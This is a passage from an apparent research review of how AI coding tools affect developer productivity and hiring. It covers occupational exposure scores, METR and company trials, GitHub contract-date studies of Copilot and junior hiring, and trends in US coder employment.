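Findings on pay also differ. Massenkoff and McCrory find that workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47% more on average than those with no observed exposure. In the Copilot data, the correlation between exposure and wages is only 0.13.

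Several newer measures try to fix these problems. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available AI models re-rate the O\*NET tasks, assuming access to a current agent that can browse the web and use office software. They also gave the models recent news and research. In the version partly fitted to Claude use, market research analysts rise from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Although the instructions assume more capable AI, the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 36.2 million to 30.1 million, mainly because the new raters rarely count software that doesn't exist yet. The raters are also fairly small models judging what larger ones can do, so their ratings may be too low.

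The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) groups occupations by exposure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which combines several measures, including the Copilot scores. Because O\*NET describes American jobs, the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, built a global index, which it updated in 2025 using worker surveys and AI predictions.

Another approach is to ask workers. Anthropic's June report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated how much of their work AI could do on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than their occupation's observed exposure and lower than its theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents work in computing, compared with 4% of US employees.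 However, respondents know their own jobs better than an outside rater does.

### Exposure and risk

According to TechInformed, BLS warns that its categories don't distinguish automating work from helping workers, and don't predict employment or the replacement of workers. The same caution applies to the other scores.

None of the scores includes customer demand, so an accountant and a software engineer could both score 0.55 and still have very different prospects.

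An average also hides how tasks fit together. Suppose a language model alone can speed up 10 of the 20 tasks in one job and can't help with the rest, while in another job all 20 tasks need extra software. Both jobs score 0.5, but in the first the worker can spend the time saved on the other ten tasks, while in the second an employer that buys the software could speed up the whole job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Gans and Goldfarb suggesting that, in some jobs, employment may not change until AI reaches every task. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis would largely fail if a job is not a collection of separate tasks.

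Legal responsibility can keep people in a job even when AI could do the work. Authorising drug refills is rated as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not observed Claude doing it. They list legal constraints and the need for human checks among the reasons AI use can lag behind ability. Such barriers may last for decades or disappear when the rules change, and exposure scores don't measure how long they will last.

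The most widely used ratings are also old. They assume a model that can take in only 2,000 words at a time and has no access to recent facts. Crane and Soto add that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it had to rely mostly on the description of AI in its instructions. Usage data are newer, but observed exposure still filters them through the old ratings, so a task that the raters considered impossible for AI in 2023 scores zero even if people now give it to Claude every day. So far, such tasks account for only 3% of Claude use.

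Massenkoff and McCrory nevertheless describe observed exposure as a measure of "displacement risk". As evidence, they show that for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, BLS projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth to 2034. The theoretical ratings alone show no such pattern. They acknowledge that the relationship is slight. The two measures are also not fully independent, because BLS has used exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that AI is most likely to affect, and observed exposure is built partly from the same ratings.

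## Experiments and field studies of how much more developers produce

Exposure scores estimate which tasks AI could speed up. Researchers have measured the actual effect by giving AI tools to some developers and not others, or by following developers before and after they adopted the tools. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a seventeenfold increase in code, largely because the studies tested different tools and measured different outcomes.

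### Trials of early tools

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then worked only as autocomplete, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, notes that only 95 developers took part, yet the result became the most repeated productivity figure in the material it covers. The task suited the tool well because a web server is a standard exercise and the developers had no existing code to understand. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

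In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random subset of their developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data.

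Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They ran their trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

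Their projects were on average more than ten years old and had over a million lines of code. Someone who has maintained such a project for years often already knows what to change, so an assistant probably helps them less. The data also end in June 2025, when coding agents had only begun to spread.

### The disappearing control group

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero.

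METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

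This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours, and AI cuts two of them to one hour each but doesn't speed up the other eight. AI then saves 18 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the trial will show no effect.

Agents also made developers' time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

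METR has since tried methods that don't require people to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on extra tasks that it makes quick, such as building an interactive dashboard, even when these matter little. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Although the trial studied different people, the discrepancy is a reason to discount self-reports.

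METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, which gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. The estimates cover only tasks that staff chose to give to an agent, so the gain across a whole job must be smaller.

The latest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in working speed. Both models were released in 2026 and nobody worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't measure the total gain over unaided work.

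### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

Field studies avoid the recruitment problem by following people in their normal jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it means adding it to the program, normally after colleagues have reviewed it.

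The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this encourages people to split their work into smaller pieces. The extra pull requests were more often new features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

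How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. Developers adopted the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each adopter's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with use, reaching 46% by April 2026. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. It could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

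Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, although these methods probably understate a gain that grows over time. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this difference may arise because productive people use AI more.

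The company was also an unusually favourable place to test AI, because it put no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, equal to about 7.5% of the median US developer's pay. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's result on mature projects.

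Reviewers did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company handed much of the work to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

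The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so quality probably did not collapse suddenly. This is weaker evidence about slower problems, because developers usually undo a change when they notice a serious fault soon afterwards, while code that works today but will be hard to modify in two years stays in the codebase.

### From code to users

Merged code is not yet a finished product, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain beyond merging. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared their activity over the next 30 weeks.

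In their data, a commit is a saved batch of changes, a repository holds the code of one project, and a release is a numbered version published for users. "Supervised agents" are those a developer watches as they work:

| Stage | All AI tools combined | Supervised agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times | +741% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | +187% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | +109% |
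| Pull requests | 2.5 times | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times | +26% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | +20% |

The combined figures add the effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues measured these effects in different people, with autocomplete users who signed up in 2022 and agent users who signed up in 2025, so they never observed a single group writing 17 times as much code. The eightfold increase that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is for supervised agents alone, and the matching rise in releases is 20%, not 30%.

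Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, which would inflate the tools' estimated effect. To check for this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made about 23% more commits in the long run, so the bias can't explain most of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

Why does the gain shrink? In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as checking and coordinating. If the previous stage delivers A times as much while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

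[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The numbers come from fitting the model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Its users changed 3.3 times as many lines. Putting A = 3.3 into the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, and putting 1.55 back in gives 1.30 times as many commits. Three more rounds give a 9% increase in releases, close to the measured 10%.

If the amount of code is infinite instead, the formula still gives only 9.5% more releases, so the gains from a tool that only writes code level off very early. Agents did better than the model predicted at most stages, which suggests that they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. The formula probably overstates the bottleneck because it holds human effort fixed at every stage, whereas an engineer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

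*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used work records from 718 other firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests also spent about 20% longer in review, but they did not go through more rounds.

Testing is another constraint. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports figures from CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. The number of automated runs rose 59%, but the median team had 7% less activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code that teams normally release from. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

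Staff at the AI company Anthropic also merged far more code, with eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. His models still imply that agents more than doubled each researcher's output. But the models assume that code is as good, line for line, as before and no more verbose, and Demirer and colleagues note that agents tend to write longer code.

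The last stage is whether people use the new software. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those from earlier months had. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not rise either. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them.

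App stores are a poor guide to most engineers' work, though. A bank's internal payment system never appears in one, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they miss software that companies write for their own use.

It is also unclear whether developers must learn to use AI well or can just wait for better models. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Demirer and colleagues credit the model. A study by He and colleagues instead found that the gain grew with accumulated use, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any model release. But the study had only 36 developers working without AI after the last release, so it could easily have missed an effect. Better models seem more likely to explain most of the recent growth in the gain.

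### Why the stage matters for jobs

The effect on employment depends on output per engineer, and estimates of that depend heavily on how you measure output. If customers wanted the same amount of software as before, a company would need 6% of its engineers based on lines of code, 40% based on pull requests, and 77% based on releases. Customers pay for working software, so releases are probably the closest of the three to what the theory requires, even if each release now contains more.

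A bottleneck also changes which work is scarce. If an agent writes a change in minutes and a person needs an hour to check it, the company can ship more by hiring people who are good at checking. This demand for reviewers lasts only as long as companies insist on human review. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests had no human review by April 2026.

Randomised trials are the best way to learn how much a particular tool raises output per person under particular conditions. They can't show how many people a company will then want, because a trial keeps the staff and the list of projects fixed and ends before the company has changed its prices or customers have changed what they buy.

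In the data from He and colleagues, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Output per person doubled at the company without a fall in the number of people writing software. This is only a hint about demand for engineers, because some of the added people may have been managers returning to coding, and nobody knows how many engineers the company would have hired without AI.

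### Novices and experts

In the company trials of Copilot, less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. But Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that the productivity gains went to experienced programmers, even though less experienced ones used AI the most, according to Utrecht University's summary, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects. A study by He and colleagues found gains of 27% for engineers in the lowest grade and 42% for senior engineers, but the difference could be due to chance.

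Percentage gains can mislead when developers start from very different levels of activity. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. But the least active gained only about 0.9 commits a week, from a base of 0.4, while the most active gained about 13, from a base of 20.7. Low activity also doesn't necessarily mean inexperience, since a senior engineer whose employer keeps its code private may publish very little on GitHub.

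The type of tool probably matters as well. Autocomplete supplies details that a beginner hasn't learned yet, whereas an agent returns a whole change that somebody has to judge. Research cited by He and colleagues found that the ability to check and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers.

Even if novices gain more from AI, companies may not hire more of them. For example, a senior engineer who can review 40 pull requests a month can support four juniors who each produce 10. If AI doubles each junior's output but reviewing takes as long as before, the senior can support only two. The team delivers the same amount, and the other two juniors are no longer needed. If AI also doubled the speed of review, all four could stay, provided the company had a use for twice as much software.

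Trials compare juniors who have AI with juniors who don't, but an employer deciding whether to hire a junior compares that person with a senior who has AI. For example, AI might raise a junior's output by 50%, from 10 tasks a month to 15. If a senior can now get the same 15 tasks done by spending a day supervising an agent, hiring the junior is harder to justify than before.

AI could also have the opposite effect, because if it lets a junior do work that used to require a senior, a company can save money by hiring juniors. Studies of output can't show which effect is larger, because they follow people who already have jobs.

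## Firms that adopted coding assistants compared with firms that had not

To learn whether AI changes how many people companies hire, researchers have compared companies that bought AI tools with companies that didn't. A plain comparison is misleading, because companies choose whether to buy. Raymond and Dillon could observe that choice in GitHub's own records for 5,414 large companies, 62% of which had bought Copilot by June 2025. The buyers were already different before GitHub launched Copilot for business customers in January 2023:

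| Before the launch | Later bought Copilot | Did not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Hires per month, as a share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in headcount, September 2021 to September 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |
| Software engineers, as a share of staff | 6.9% | 3.7% |

After November 2022, technical hiring at companies that eventually bought Copilot fell by about 10% relative to companies that never did, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Whether AI appears to cut or add jobs therefore depends on whether a researcher looks at hiring or headcount.

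The pandemic hiring boom can produce both results even if AI has no effect. Suppose two companies each have 100 engineers at the start of 2021 and lose 20 every year. The first hires 20 a year throughout. The second hires 60 in 2021, 40 in 2022 and 20 a year after that. It buys Copilot in 2023, but this doesn't affect how many engineers it hires or loses. The second company's hires fall from an average of 50 a year before the purchase to 20 a year after it, yet its average year-end headcount rises from 150 to 160.

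Similarly, the real companies that eventually bought Copilot hired unusually fast in 2021, then their hiring fell back towards that of the others, without layoffs of the people they had taken on. Technical hiring began to slow in March 2022, ten months before the launch. Even companies that never bought Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

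Lining companies up by the month they bought Copilot appears to show hires falling by 5% and technical headcount rising by 2%. Both trends were under way before the purchase, so the comparison doesn't establish that Copilot caused them.

### A natural experiment in contract dates

Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's contract calendar because it made some companies buy Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

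All 5,414 companies already used GitHub Enterprise, a service for storing and reviewing code that doesn't include AI. At large companies like these, a developer usually can't install a new tool without approval from legal, security and purchasing staff. They already meet GitHub's sales staff at a scheduled contract review about once a year, so that is the easiest time to add a product. Before Copilot existed, the share of companies buying extra GitHub licences rose from about 10% to 40% around a review.

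The natural experiment uses the date GitHub had recorded in December 2022 for each company's first review after the launch. A company due for review in February 2023 had an earlier opportunity to buy Copilot than one due in November. Comparing companies that have had their review with those still waiting in the same month removes the effects of interest rates and the end of the boom, as long as these affected both groups equally.

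Companies with early and late reviews were similar in hiring rate, industry and mix of employees. They differed in size, because GitHub's sales staff earned more on big contracts and had signed the largest customers early in the year. Allowing large and small companies to follow different trends barely changes the results. Companies also don't seem to have bought Copilot in anticipation of a review. Among those without it, about 4% bought it in each month before the review, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

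The companies employ about 38% of the US programming workforce, in a broad count that includes systems analysts, network administrators and IT managers.

### From 7.6% to 29%

Twelve months after a review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if they were still waiting for a review, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Technical hiring covers eight roles, including software, data, cybersecurity and quality assurance engineers. The fall is barely statistically significant at the 5% level, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5% to 14%.

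The 7.6% is an average over all reviewed companies, most of which either already had Copilot or still didn't buy it. If a review affects hiring only by leading companies to buy Copilot, then the fifth or so that it prompted to buy must account for the entire drop. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide one effect by the other:

effect of Copilot on hiring = effect of a review on hiring ÷ effect of a review on adoption

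They do this in logarithms. The fall of 7.6% is −0.079, and −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or 34% fewer hires. Their headline figure of 29% comes from a separate estimate with quarterly data:

| One year after a review | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share of companies with Copilot | 19.3 points | 21.5 points |
| Fall in technical hiring, all reviewed companies | 7.6% | 7.0% |
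| Is that fall statistically significant? | Yes | No |
| Implied fall at companies prompted to buy | 34% | 29% |

The interval around the 29% estimate runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more, so it includes zero. The evidence that hiring slowed after a review is fairly good, but the evidence on how much Copilot reduced hiring at the companies that bought it is much weaker. The estimate is probably imprecise partly because contracts run on an annual cycle, so few companies can still have been waiting for a review by the time the first ones were a year past theirs.

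In July 2026, Raymond and Dillon presented an earlier estimate of a 36% fall, with an interval from 3% to 65%. The estimate is now 29%, mostly because it uses quarterly instead of monthly data. The monthly estimate has only moved from 36% to 34%.

The average company made about 55 technical hires a quarter before the launch. A 29% cut would leave it with 39, which is a large change for job seekers but a small one for a company with 823 technical workers. The 7.6% average fall means only 16 fewer hires over a year, or about 2% of technical staff. The estimated fall in technical headcount is 1.6%, which is consistent with this arithmetic but too small to distinguish from zero. Raymond and Dillon would need a gap of about 3.5% to detect a change, and that would take about two years to develop. The lack of a detectable change is therefore not evidence that headcount stayed the same.

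Departures rose by an estimated 2.9%, which is also indistinguishable from zero, and a rise of more than about 12% is unlikely. Companies seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than laying off existing staff.

### Which engineers companies stopped hiring

The fall in hiring was very uneven. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate from job descriptions how much of each role was coding. Software engineers, application developers, data engineers and quality assurance engineers scored highest, while infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers scored lower. They also divided positions into junior ones, ranging from interns to early-career staff, and more experienced ones. "Junior" is broader than it sounds, since the average junior software engineer in the data finished a bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job.

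Only the combination of a high coding share and junior level predicted a larger fall in hiring. A year after a review, junior hiring in the four code-heavy roles had fallen by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four. This gap is significant at the 1% level, which makes it statistically firmer than the overall result. There was no such gap in hiring of experienced workers.

For junior software engineers alone, hiring was about 10% lower after a review, which implies a drop of about 40% at companies prompted to buy Copilot. The interval for the 40% estimate runs from 72% fewer hires to 1% more, so it just includes zero. Before the launch, 72% of junior technical hires went into code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that Copilot reduced this share to 52%.

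Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change detectably, though this result is also imprecise. The central estimate is a 15% fall, and the interval ranges from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than half.

In the second half of the year after a review, the experienced engineers whom companies hired had 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree on average, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies also hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while internal appointments did not fall. Raymond and Dillon infer from the backgrounds of the people hired that employers raised their requirements, though these people's online profiles often lack a degree or a graduation date.

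Companies did not measurably shift hiring to India, where more than half of them had technical staff. Technical hiring fell by an estimated 6% in India and 3% in companies' home countries, but the Indian figure is so uncertain that a rise or fall of a third would also fit the data.

Less experienced developers gained more from Copilot in the company trials, yet companies with Copilot hired fewer of them. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a junior developer's coding tasks are easier to separate from the rest of the job, so a senior developer with a coding assistant can take them over. They can't confirm this because they don't observe who does which tasks.

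### Tests of other explanations

The 29% is an effect of Copilot only if nothing else about a contract review reduces hiring. A company might, for example, set its budget and hiring targets when it reviews its software contracts.

Raymond and Dillon tested this by moving every review date back a year, to before Copilot's launch, and looking for a fall in hiring that Copilot could not have caused. They found no significant effect. But this placebo test can follow companies for only two quarters, and the fall after the real reviews appears mainly in the third and fourth. After two quarters, technical hiring was about 3% lower following the placebo reviews and 5% lower following the real ones. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the two are too close to tell apart. The test is more reassuring about junior software engineers, whose hiring barely changed after the placebo reviews.

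In a second placebo test, accountant hiring did not fall after a review. It should have fallen if firms had frozen all hiring or bought office AI tools at the same meeting. A freeze on technical hiring alone would not have affected accountants, but it should have reduced hiring of infrastructure and cybersecurity juniors as much as hiring of junior coders. Hiring of junior coders fell more, so the pattern across roles is better evidence that Copilot was the cause than either placebo test.

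### How much of the slowdown, and at which companies

Average technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, which matches the estimated effect of Copilot only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon calculate Copilot's share of that slowdown under three assumptions:

- about 10%, if they apply the average effect of a review to every company
- 19%, if they apply the larger effect only to companies that a review prompted to buy
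- 51%, if every buyer cut hiring as much as those companies did

The last assumption is doubtful. Companies that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have had bigger plans for it, and could have cut hiring by more or by less. Even so, about half of the slowdown would have other causes.

The results describe large, established companies that are 47 years old on average. Small or young companies might respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring more engineers. Candidates these large companies turned away may also have found work elsewhere, so the study can't show how many engineering jobs the economy gained or lost.

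The data end in June 2025 and cover Copilot, an assistant that completed code and answered questions. Anthropic and Cursor, another maker of AI coding tools, started selling business versions only after that. Agents might replace more of junior engineers' work, or start to replace senior work. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected too much of Copilot, in which case some of the lost hiring could return.

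Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond has received a Microsoft fellowship. It is unclear which result would benefit the company, because a finding of fewer junior hires could help it sell Copilot to finance directors but harm its reputation more widely.

### Junior employment at companies that recruited AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied a much wider group, with data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms in all industries. They had no purchase records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone to build generative AI into the firm's own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, accounting for under 4% of the firms but 16% of employment.

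Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% at adopters within six quarters, relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had for years. The junior decline was sharper in occupations with high exposure scores. It came from fewer hires, since junior departures also fell.

Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate in their May 2026 revision that junior hiring fell by about 4 people per firm per quarter, or 80% of the earlier average of 5. That percentage is misleading, because the average appears to include all the small firms that never adopted. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so a drop of 4 is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

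The timing complicates the comparison, because junior employment started to fall in early 2023, when few of these firms had yet advertised for an integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers saw ChatGPT, expected to automate junior work and stopped hiring for it in advance. Alternatively, the kind of firm that later adopted AI may already have been cutting back for other reasons. More than half of the adopters were in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the other firms.

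Several checks make this second explanation less likely. The 9% fall remains when the researchers compare juniors with seniors at the same firm and allow for different trends in each industry. Adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier interest rate changes. Junior employment is flat for the two years before a firm's first integrator advert and 8% lower two years after it. But no outside event decided which firms adopted, whereas the contract calendar did for Copilot, so something that hit juniors especially hard at these firms could still produce the same pattern.

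### More hiring at adopters, and no effect in Denmark

Other researchers have found the opposite. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies with Copilot were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. According to Amor's interview with Carpanelli, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the study covers about 26,000 companies from 2018 to 2024 and compares Copilot buyers with similar companies that didn't buy it. The increase in the likelihood of hiring was 6.6% for entry-level engineers.

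This measure records whether a company hired anyone, not how many people it hired. A company might hire twelve graduates every September and no one else. If it switches to hiring one graduate a month for ten months, it becomes ten times as likely to hire in a given month, but it hires two fewer people a year. Raymond and Dillon looked at the same yes-or-no outcome for technical workers in general and found no detectable change, even though the number of hires fell. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline results.

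Selection is also a more serious problem for Baird and colleagues, because they can match companies only on characteristics they observe. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters tended to have more resources and technical experience, and that the increase in hiring partly reflects this. She finds it reassuring that the increase was larger at companies where more engineers used Copilot, but a company planning to expand its engineering team has a reason both to hire and to buy more licences. The researchers checked share prices and found no sign that companies that bought Copilot were on a better financial path. They all work for LinkedIn or GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so studies with links to Microsoft have reported both increases and decreases in junior hiring.

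In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, and linked the answers to government records. They found that adopting AI had almost exactly zero effect on earnings and hours worked, according to *The Bottom Rung*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

This is good evidence against large pay cuts or reduced hours for people who use AI at work, but weak evidence about hiring, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without changing the earnings or hours of its existing staff. An average over 11 occupations could also hide a fall among junior programmers.

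| Study | Who is compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Large companies before and after a contract review | Number of technical hires | 7.6% lower after a review |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that did or didn't advertise for AI integrators | Junior employment, all occupations | About 9% lower |
| Baird and colleagues | Copilot buyers and similar companies | Whether a company hires any engineer that month | 3–5% more likely |
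| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, by AI use | Earnings and hours | About zero |

The studies probably disagree more because they measure different outcomes than because they cover different countries. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study by Lodefalk and colleagues that did find a fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden, where the labour market is much like Denmark's. Differences between companies also matter. Baird and colleagues' sample is nearly five times as large as GitHub's group of big customers and probably includes many smaller firms, where growth in hiring is more plausible.

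The studies directly conflict only on entry-level engineers. One found that companies with Copilot hired them more often, while another found that such companies hired far fewer. The contract-date study deserves more weight here because it best accounts for selection and counts hires, although its 40% figure is too imprecise to take literally.

None of the four studies covers the period since agents came into routine use. Raymond and Dillon point out that their method would work for newer tools, because software companies sell upgrades and larger AI budgets to existing customers at the same kind of scheduled review.

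## Has the number of programmers stopped growing?

National figures, unlike comparisons of firms, can show whether the occupation as a whole has stopped growing. Crane and Soto found that it is still growing, but much more slowly. The number of US coders grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 1% a year afterwards. They attribute roughly 3 percentage points of the slowdown to something that affected coders but not their coworkers in other occupations, and they think AI is the most likely cause. These views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

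### Comparing coders with their coworkers

O\*NET, the government's database of job tasks, also rates how important programming is in most occupations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto count an occupation as coding if it scores above 2.76. The cutoff narrowly includes computer scientists and web developers (2.78), who make up a third of all coders, and narrowly excludes IT managers (2.75). Software developers have no official rating, so Crane and Soto gave them a 4, based on developers' own accounts of their duties.

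The employment figures come from the government's monthly household survey. That survey has recently shown slower job growth than the survey of employers (0.3% against 1.2% in the year to March 2024), which would make many occupations appear to slow down when they hadn't. Crane and Soto correct for this by scaling the household figures to match the employers' total. They then fit one growth rate to the months before November 2022 and another to the months after:

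| Coder employment, growth per year | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where more than 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

Growth stopped altogether in the industries that rely most on coders. But these industries had other troubles in 2022. To separate those from a shock to coders, Crane and Soto estimate how many coders there would be if each industry had kept coders as a fixed share of its workforce:

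predicted coder growth = sum over industries of (share of coders who work there × growth in the industry's other staff)

Suppose 60% of coders work for IT contractors and 40% for banks. If the number of other staff grows 5% at the contractors and 1% at the banks, predicted coder growth is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4%. If the number of coders actually grows 1%, the 2.4-point shortfall must come from something specific to coders.

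Before ChatGPT, the actual number of coders was already growing about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than this prediction. Afterwards, the gap was 4.2 points a year. Crane and Soto count only the 3.2-point difference as the new shock, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 4.5 points. This means that the number of coders grew about 3 points a year more slowly than it would have if the earlier trend relative to coworkers had continued, not that it fell by 3% a year.

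Crane and Soto also tried the method on older occupations with well-known histories. The number of bank tellers was roughly flat after 1980, but it would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank staff, so the method detects cash machines replacing tellers' work. It attributes most of the decline in sewing machine operators to the shrinking of the US textile industry, which also seems right.

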